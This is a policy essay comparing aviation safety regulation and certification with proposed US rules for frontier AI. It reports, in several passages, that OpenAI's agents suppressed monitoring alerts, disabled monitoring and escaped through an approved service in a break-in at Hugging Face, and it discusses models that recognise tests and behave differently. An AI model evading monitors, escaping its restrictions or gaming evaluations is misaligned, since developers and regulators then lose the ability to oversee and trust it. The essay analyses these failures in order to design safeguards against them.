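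The prosecution probably deterred Boeing less than the 20-month grounding, which cost the company around $20 billion. It would be unfair to blame the criminal case for the door plug, because the charge concerned lying to the FAA, not careless assembly. But the May 2024 finding concerned exactly what Boeing had promised to fix. Prosecutors had let the company report on its own progress for three years, and an independent monitor might have alerted them to the problem sooner.

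### Regulators that promote or depend on an industry

From 1958 the law required the FAA to promote aviation as well as regulate it. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people. Three months earlier, an FAA office had suggested that the agency consider recertifying the airline, but ValuJet had kept flying. Later that year Congress removed the promotion of air commerce from the FAA's mandate and made safety the agency's highest priority. In 1974 Congress had split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

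A new mandate did not stop FAA managers from siding with Boeing against their own engineers on the MAX. Even so, Congress would be taking an unnecessary risk if it asked an AI regulator to both promote the industry and keep it safe. The three leading AI bills would all put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. If Congress wants it there, it could at least write into the law that safety comes before growth.

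The other warning is that a regulator may lack expertise. The FAA had too few engineers on the MAX to tell what Boeing had left out. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally cautious about new rules and expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls talent the scarcest resource. This shortage doesn't excuse every failure, since an FAA inspector did not need specialist knowledge of aerodynamics to notice that Boeing's workers kept removing parts without recording it.

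### Spaceflight's long wait for rules

Congress took a different approach to commercial spaceflight. The FAA licenses launches to protect people on the ground, but since 2004 the law has barred it from making rules to protect those on board, except in response to a design or practice that has already caused a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. Passengers sign a form acknowledging that the government has not certified the spacecraft as safe.

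The reasoning was that companies were trying very different designs, and that early rules might favour a bad one or kill the industry. Congress meant the ban to last eight years but has extended it several times, most recently to January 2028.

In October 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight, killing the co-pilot. He had unlocked part of the tail too early, and the company that built the craft had not protected it against that single mistake. The NTSB found that FAA managers had filtered out their technical staff's questions that did not seem to concern public safety. A spacecraft's safety for its crew is hard to separate from its safety for people underneath it, so a ban on regulating one can weaken oversight of the other.

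People who want to postpone AI rules similarly argue that the technology is immature. But space passengers choose to take the risk, whereas Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. The repeated extensions also show that an industry can keep arguing for decades that it is not yet mature.

### What authorities can do to AI developers now

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, about six weeks after issuing his subpoena. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety while knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta calls this a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The Hugging Face break-in did not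 meet SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, but a nuisance claim does not depend on that definition.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in. Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring.

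If Bonta wins, a judge could impose conditions as strict as a regulator's. But the judge would design them for one company, possibly years after the incident, with no published standard to start from. The Boeing prosecution lasted almost five years, and the company never went to trial.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, is also investigating safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Nolan. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. Under SB 53, California can seek up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

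The US government's strongest tool is export controls, which Congress did not design for AI safety. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) adds that OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies said the government's actions were out of proportion to the safety problems officials had identified.

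By October the administration had a framework for reviewing models but had not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that it is unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Unlike Boeing, which can read the FAA's requirements before it designs an aircraft, AI developers cannot be sure what requirements their models must meet. Outsiders cannot check whether officials treat rival companies alike.

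American authorities can therefore fine an AI developer an amount it will barely notice, or stop it from offering a model at all. They lack clear legal power to take intermediate steps, such as capping the number of agents a company runs until it fixes its monitoring.

### Five proposals for a regulator

In July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA is a private organisation that the industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan inside the administration. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills are before Congress.

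| Proposal | Strongest power | Who would test models? | Who would be in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA-style body | Keeping a model off the US market, once taking part becomes compulsory | The body's own experts | An industry-funded board under federal supervision |
| FRONTIER Act | Blocking a dangerous model | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Refusing the approval that a model needs before release | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce Department |
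| SAFE AI Act | Blocking a model, or limiting how fast a company's models improve | Government evaluators | The Commerce Department |

Senator Maria Cantwell has published a framework too. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) assesses it for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and argues that a federal law will help only if it replaces state laws, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. The current versions of the three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies asked the Senate to do in September. The groups also asked for binding standards set by the government instead of by companies.

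Aviation partly supports Londono. Boeing does not need fifty states to approve its designs, and few people think it should. But the states gave way to a federal regulator that already had binding standards and inspectors. Congress could also set one standard and let several bodies enforce it. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) says an earlier draft let state attorneys general share enforcement so that the federal government would not be a "single point of failure". The 2019 grounding shows why having more than one enforcer matters, since foreign regulators protected their own passengers while the FAA was still waiting.

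The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are the closest equivalent to a grounding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes them as they stood in July. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its release, internal use or development. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day, so a company that ignored an order for 90 days could owe $900 million, a significant sum even for OpenAI.

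The July version also required the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The requirement would exempt start-ups because it covered only developers with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. But each developer would still choose and pay its own verifier.

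The bill also had gaps. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that it gave whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations. The title of a LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, makes another complaint, which is serious given how few engineers the FAA had to oversee Boeing. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service), so some of these details may have changed. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version contains no binding federal safety standards.

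Only the SAFE AI Act has something like the cap on 737 production. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or the resources it puts into developing new ones. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. A regulator could use such limits as the FAA used its cap, relaxing them once a company had shown that its controls worked. They would be harder to enforce than the cap because inspectors can count finished aircraft, whereas capabilities are difficult to measure and a company can use a model internally without anyone outside noticing.

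*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a more thorough version of this, based on the FAA's process for certifying aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a large model, not just before releasing it. During training, the regulator would set requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. The proposal lists unsanctioned use, including inside the company, among its main enforcement problems, and calls for better ways to track computing power.

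### Would the largest companies control the regulator?

A regulator funded by the companies it oversees has a conflict of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations compares such a regulator to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to address this by having more public members than industry members on its board, but the public members' interests can shift over time. FINRA can also do without any one firm because it oversees more than 3,000, whereas a body for frontier AI would depend on about five.

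The Council on Foreign Relations proposes that only neutral funders pay for writing the safety standards, while companies could help pay for shared testing equipment. This is sensible, but aviation shows that it would not be enough. The FAA gets most of its money from taxes, such as those on passengers and fuel, not from Boeing, but it still deferred to Boeing because it depended on the company for information and expertise.

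Large companies can also influence a regulator before it exists. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. The July FRONTIER Act carried some of the same risk, because it would have made its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That might have ruled out using export controls for that purpose. Congress should check whether any new law would remove powers the government already has.

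### Would the president control it?

In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, concludes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A president could use an AI regulator to punish a company he disliked or to approve a friend's model without scrutiny.

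Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, would give an AI commission powers to investigate, require disclosures, make rules, impose penalties and issue emergency orders, but he is unsure whether it should license models. He prefers five commissioners to a single head, and suggests that the president could publicly promise not to remove them without good cause, though nobody could enforce that promise.

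Gadinis instead wants an independent private board to write safety standards and a corps of auditors to check that developers follow them. He bases this on the international board for accounting standards. Securities regulators can veto that board's appointments but have no other say, and more than 140 jurisdictions require its standards. A similar board could protect AI safety standards from political interference. But accounting standards bind companies because governments and stock exchanges require them. A private board could not order OpenAI to switch off a model, so an official would still have to do that.

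The FAA has never been independent of the president, and its record is mixed. In March 2019 Boeing's chief executive phoned Trump to say the MAX was safe, but Trump announced its grounding himself the next day. The SpaceX case is less reassuring. In September 2024 the FAA proposed fining the company $633,000 for breaking the terms of its launch licences, and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, called on the head of the FAA, Michael Whitaker, to resign. Whitaker left when Trump took office in January 2025, about 15 months into a five-year term. Nothing public shows that Musk's demand was the reason, but the next head of the FAA almost certainly knew about it.

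This risk has been tolerable in aviation partly because others can check the FAA's work. The FAA publishes its standards, courts can review its decisions, the NTSB criticises it and foreign regulators can refuse to follow it. An AI regulator under the president's control would be much less worrying with the same checks, but the administration's unpublished framework has few of them.

### Delay, and the race with China

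AI regulation could be delayed both before a law passes and after. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. A new Congress begins in January, and members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The July FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write the main rules. Hassabis's body could begin sooner because companies would join voluntarily.

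It makes sense to give a regulator emergency powers first. In January 2024 the FAA grounded aircraft within a day, long before the NTSB had explained the missing bolts. Congress could similarly let an AI regulator demand information and halt a dangerous model immediately, and give it longer to write detailed standards.

The other kind is the delay to each product. The 737-10 first flew in June 2021, and the FAA certified it more than five years later. No AI company could wait that long, because its model would be obsolete by then. But an AI regulator does not have to copy the FAA's timetable. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release.

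Any delay could help Chinese developers. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, Trump's adviser David Sacks called it "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. His worry is reasonable if strict rules slow American companies while Chinese rivals carry on.

In aviation, however, Boeing fell behind Airbus after weak oversight. It had hurried the MAX into service to keep up with Airbus. In 2018 Boeing delivered 806 airliners and Airbus 800, but in 2024 Boeing delivered 348 and Airbus 766. The pandemic hurt both companies and a strike hurt Boeing, so the MAX crashes do not explain the whole gap. China did not let its airlines resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA had cleared it.

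Strict certification can also keep rivals out. China's C919 airliner has carried passengers since 2023, but it has been hard to sell abroad without American or European certification. An American approval rule would protect AI developers less, because anyone can download some Chinese models, such as GLM-5.2. It would still help them sell to hospitals, banks and governments that want proof of safety before they buy.

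## Where does the comparison between aircraft and AI models fail?

A regulator can require proof of safety only if engineers know how to produce it. Engineers worked out how to do this for airliners over several decades, but they mostly have not done so for large AI models, and some of the obstacles may be permanent.

### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA requires a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". Its circular explaining the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects it to happen during the working life of all aircraft of that type. That is about 10^-9 per flight hour, or once in a billion hours.

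The limit of 10^-9 per flight hour comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. To avoid adding up every hazard, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each a hundredth of the allowance. The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft.

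Suppose a manufacturer tried to prove this by testing alone. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for T hours without failing is e^(-λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than λ, the manufacturer has to run the system without a failure for so long that a system with that rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Solving e^(-λT) = 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ.

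| Highest acceptable failure rate | Where it applies | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 per demand | Software that shuts down a nuclear reactor | 3,000 demands |
| 10^-5 per hour | "Major" failures on an airliner, which significantly reduce safety margins | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| 10^-7 per hour | "Hazardous" failures, which could kill a few people | 30 million hours, or 3,400 years |
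| 10^-9 per hour | Catastrophic failures | 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years |

The figures in years assume one aircraft running day and night. A thousand aircraft would still need 342 years without a single failure among them to pass the last test.

Finding and fixing faults along the way does not help enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took data from an experiment in which a program failed less often each time a programmer removed a bug. If the trend continued, the programmer would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability that aircraft need, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

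### How aviation avoids the test

Engineers split the problem into parts they can test. They can show that a pump fails less than once in 100,000 hours by running 100 pumps for about four months without a failure. If an aircraft has two such pumps but needs only one, and the pumps fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

Multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities is valid only if the pumps fail independently, so engineers also look for events that could disable both at once, such as a fire or a burst tyre. With rare exceptions, the FAA does not accept a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability. MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time, shows why that rule matters.

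Redundancy is harder to achieve in software, because two copies of a program make the same mistake at the same moment. Separate teams can write different versions, but Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can show by experiment that the versions fail independently at the very low failure rates aircraft require.

Aviation regulators therefore control how companies write software. The main standard is DO-178C, which the FAA's *AC 20-115D* describes as a set of objectives, activities and evidence. It has five levels, from E for software that cannot affect safety to A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. At level A, developers must trace every system requirement to specific code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), code that no requirement explains counts against the applicant even if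 it works.

The tests must also cover the code's logic thoroughly. Suppose a program applies the brakes only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has armed the system. The developer must show that the brakes come on when both conditions are true and stay off when either one alone is false.

This approach seems to work, though not even specialists know exactly how well. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, wrote that nobody had yet attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. But a higher level in the standard requires more evidence that the code is correct, which is not the same as a measured failure rate. Rushby connects the two with a simple formula:

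P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and use testing to bring the probability that it fails below 10^-3. Aviation in effect assumes that any flaw will cause a failure, so it has to make the probability of a flaw tiny. Rushby doubted that the standard achieved a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour. Software had contributed to several incidents on aircraft types that had flown far less than a billion hours, which suggested a true rate of perhaps 10^-7 per hour or worse.

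*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) presents the 10^-9 limit as the kind of measuring instrument that AI regulation lacks. A numerical target would be useful, but aviation has never measured whether its software meets that limit. It instead requires a careful process and then monitors how the software performs over millions of flights.

### Why a neural network resists each method

A large language model consists mainly of billions of numbers, which a training process adjusts automatically. Researchers can sometimes identify what a pattern inside the model does, but they can't yet divide a frontier model into parts with known functions and failure rates, as engineers can with an aircraft's hydraulic system.

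Redundancy helps less with AI models than with aircraft, because a second copy of a model has the same weaknesses as the first. A different company's model may catch some of the first model's mistakes, but the two may share blind spots if they learned from much the same text.

DO-178C fits AI models worst of all. Engineers don't write a requirement for each number in a model, so the numbers can't be traced back to requirements. Zietsman quotes a report from EASA's work on neural networks, which found that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". Testing all the code doesn't solve this. The program that runs a model is short and mostly multiplies and adds, so a test could run every line without revealing whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

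EASA is trying to make machine learning certifiable by keeping each system's job narrow. EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask what task a system supports, where its operating limits lie, what it should not be used for, and whether its training data represent the conditions it will meet. EASA's detailed specifications are still proposals. In June 2026 it also proposed guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and on operations with no human present.

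Even for narrow systems, engineers have to combine methods. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which examines a system for preventing mid-air collisions, cites a review that found no single method sufficient at every level of risk. Mathematical proof, monitoring during operation and limits on the system's design each meet only some of the requirements.

Monitoring may be the easiest of these to adapt. Rushby describes a simple program that monitors a complicated one. If the complicated program breaks a safety rule, the monitor raises an alarm so that other systems ignore that program's output. Engineers can check the monitor thoroughly because it is simple. An AI developer could similarly use a filter that lets an agent contact only approved addresses. But a simple program can't detect whether an agent is misleading its user. And OpenAI's agents escaped through a service the company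 had approved, so a developer would need to test its own filter by attacking it before relying on it.

### No fixed purpose

An airliner carries people and cargo between airports, within known limits of speed, height and weight. O'Connor explains in *The Right Stuff for AI* that test crews establish these limits by taxiing first, then making a short flight around the airfield, and only later moving towards the edges of what the designers intended. A general-purpose model, by contrast, may write a poem, diagnose a rash and search a company's network on the same day.

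An AI model can have thousands of uses, which weakens certification because a regulator can't approve it for a single intended use. This also undermines the testing calculation. Rushby notes in *Explaining Certification* that valid statistical testing needs an operational profile, a description of how often each situation arises in real use. Three thousand successful tests are weak evidence of a model's reliability if customers mostly use it in ways the tests didn't cover.

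EU law partly recognises the problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the AI Act classifies "high-risk" systems mainly by their use, but the most powerful general-purpose models by what they can do. *Beyond Training* describes how users can extend a trained model's abilities by giving it tools, memory or more computing time. A regulator that approved only the model might therefore miss what it could do as an agent.

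A general-purpose model can still have a limited task in a particular product. A hospital could buy an agent that reads appointment requests and can only propose times, and a regulator could test it on that task. Aviation's methods therefore suit products built on a model better than they suit the model itself. But a developer has to control the model before anyone has decided what to use it for.

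### Models change faster than the rules

According to Rushby, new generations of aircraft arrive 10 or 20 years apart, which gives a slow committee time to write standards. Twenty years passed between DO-178B and the next version. But only about three months separated METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol from press reports about the risks of a later OpenAI model, Astra.

The pace of AI development weakens both certification and accident investigation. An investigator who takes a year to explain a crash can still help passengers, because the same type of aircraft will fly for decades. An AI developer may retire a model within a year of its failure, although its successors could share the fault. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

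Aviation has a partial answer in DO-330, its standard for the tools engineers use to develop and check software. If a company changes the conditions in which it uses an approved tool, it must show that the approval still applies. Zietsman wants a similar rule for the written instructions that govern AI agents. Each document would have to state when it expires, how someone will check the agent's work and what counts as success. A company could adopt this rule with little effort, and doing so would expose gaps in its plans. But the agent might not follow the instructions, so a complete document proves much less than a complete software specification does in aviation.

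An airliner takes months to build, while a developer can run another copy of a model almost at once. If one conversation in a million led to serious harm, a service with a billion conversations a day would cause serious harm 1,000 times a day, even though a tester might use it for weeks without seeing a problem. Mechanics have to repair aircraft one by one, whereas a developer can correct all the copies it runs itself within hours. However, it can't correct copies that people have downloaded.

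### Failures that nobody notices

An airliner crash soon becomes public, but people harmed by a model's bad medical advice may never connect the advice with what happened to them. Even when an agent acts on the outside world, its developer may not notice, as when Anthropic missed the false tip to the Philadelphia police for about two months.

When AI failures go unnoticed, investigators and reporting systems have nothing to work on, and regulators lose their best check on whether the other safeguards work. If fatal airline accidents doubled for several years, the FAA would know something was wrong. But a low number of reported AI incidents could mean either that models are behaving well or that nobody is looking for failures.

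Failures are easier to notice in aircraft than in AI models, but the difference is smaller for underlying faults. The 737 MAX carried passengers for well over a year before its flaw caused a crash. AI agents also leave logs, so a law could require developers to have people read a random sample of logs from agents with access to sensitive systems. This would give an estimate of how often those agents misbehave, including in cases nobody reported.

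### Passing the test without being safe

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which an aircraft cannot do. A model may also look for a way round the restrictions on it, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face break-in.

This weakens every safeguard that relies on testing, including independent evaluation. The calculation above assumes that the system behaves the same way in testing as in service. If it doesn't, running more tests will make the tester more confident in a wrong estimate.

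Regulators have faced a similar problem with cars. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Outside researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. However, Volkswagen's engineers knew what they had written, so investigators could question them and read the code. An AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently in tests, and can't simply look up the reason.

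### Harm before release

Before a regulator approves an aircraft, test flights mainly endanger the crew and people below. But an AI model can do harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. Kierans and colleagues give the examples of a model that escapes control and a stolen model that thieves use to help develop weapons.

An approval rule that applied only at release would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. That is a flaw in this particular rule, and flight testing offers a better one. A developer could first run an agent with no outside connections, then with a few, and widen its access only after reviewing how it behaved. A regulator could require evidence at each stage, as *Certified Safe* proposes for training.

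### Accidents that leave no second chance

Much of aviation's knowledge came from crashes. Society could recover from each one, and engineers used what they learned to protect later passengers. If an AI system helped someone start a severe pandemic, or if people permanently lost control of a very capable system, the lesson might come too late to use. Investigation is therefore a weaker safeguard against such disasters, however good the investigators are.

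How much weight this deserves depends on how likely such disasters are, and experts disagree widely about that. Kierans and colleagues accept that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks can seem less clear than those of nuclear power. Most AI incidents so far have done limited damage, and developers can learn from them as airlines learn from near misses.

The FAA also expects manufacturers to list, early in a design, how each of the aircraft's functions could fail, alone or together with others, and how bad the result would be. An AI developer could do the same for an agent's permissions, asking what would happen if the agent misused each password it holds. The list would be less complete than an aircraft's, because nobody knows everything a frontier model can do.

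### How much of this is because AI is young?

Aircraft turned out to be predictable enough to regulate, even though aviation in 1925 lacked most of what now makes it look so different from AI. American federal law did not provide for licensing pilots or certifying aircraft until 1926. The 10^-9 limit grew out of work in the 1960s, and the first version of DO-178 appeared in 1982.

O'Connor, a former flight-test engineer, says it is not yet clear whether AI is hard to test because of its nature, because researchers lack the right instruments, or because it has not had aviation's decades of experience. He takes hope from medicine, where researchers have learned a great deal about the human body despite its complexity. Better instruments could help with the missing requirements and the unexplained behaviour, but they will not necessarily stop a capable system from looking for ways round its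 restrictions, a problem engineers never had with aircraft in the 1920s. AI regulators also cannot count on having 40 years to develop their methods, because hundreds of millions of people already use the technology.

AI developers can also replay incidents and run thousands of copies of a model at once, which early aviation could not do. Butler and Finelli show how much this could matter. Under their assumptions, testing a flight control system that handles ten inputs a second takes over a million years. If the system handled only one input a month, and each took a tenth of a second to test, testing would take 16 days.

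Some AI agents are closer to the second case. Suppose a regulator allowed one serious breach of an agent's permissions in a million tasks. To show that the agent met this limit, the developer would need about 3 million tasks without a breach. If each took ten minutes, 10,000 copies could finish in 50 hours. The result would be convincing only if the tasks resembled real work and the agent did not behave better because it recognised the test. For an agent with a narrow job, a developer could meet the first condition by drawing on past tasks. The second is much harder to meet, so research on whether models recognise tests may be more useful than running more tests.

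### Where other industries are a better guide

Researchers who compare AI with established industries disagree about how closely to follow them. Kierans and colleagues describe one group that would transfer existing safety controls with few changes. Another group has tried hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices on machine learning. They found real hazards this way, but concluded that developers must also keep monitoring systems after release. Kierans and colleagues side with a third group, which would match each kind of harm to the industry that handles it best. This approach seems the most sensible because the differences above affect some safeguards much more than others.

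Nuclear power is a better guide than aviation to rare disasters and to harm that occurs before a model's release. Kierans and colleagues consider it the most direct parallel to frontier AI, since both could cause damage too large for any company to pay for. In the United States, a plant's owner needs a licence before loading fuel, not just before selling electricity. Operators are also liable for harm that outsiders cause if the plant's security was inadequate, and the same principle would suit AI developers whose models are stolen. The comparison is weaker on prediction, because physicists understand reactors far better than anyone understands frontier models.

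According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the software that protects Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to work in all but one in 1,000 emergencies. That target is modest enough that engineers can test whether the software meets it. An AI developer could likewise set a testable target for the system that shuts down its agents, even if it can't set one for the agents themselves.

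Medicines are a better comparison than aircraft for products that work for reasons nobody fully understands. A regulator can approve a drug because trials show that it helps, without knowing every step of how it works in the body. International guidance asks companies to define precisely what effect they are measuring before a trial starts, which makes it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards. Dave and colleagues group clinical trials with aviation as fields where compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports correct for private incentives.

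American rules for medical devices also deal with rapid change. As Zietsman explains, a manufacturer can specify in advance how it may change an AI device and what performance would require it to go back to the regulator. But trials miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, it could still affect almost one patient in 1,000. Tests of AI models have a further problem that drug trials don't, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

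Finance is a better guide than aviation to statistical models that companies keep using and changing. In 2011 the Federal Reserve told banks to document such models, have independent staff check them and monitor their performance against set limits. Bank supervisors are also used to dealing with companies that have reasons to hide bad news and with problems that spread quickly between firms. But the 2008 crisis showed that banks and regulators can trust the same wrong model. Finance is also a limited guide to harms such as a pandemic, which a government can't undo as easily as it can replace lost deposits.
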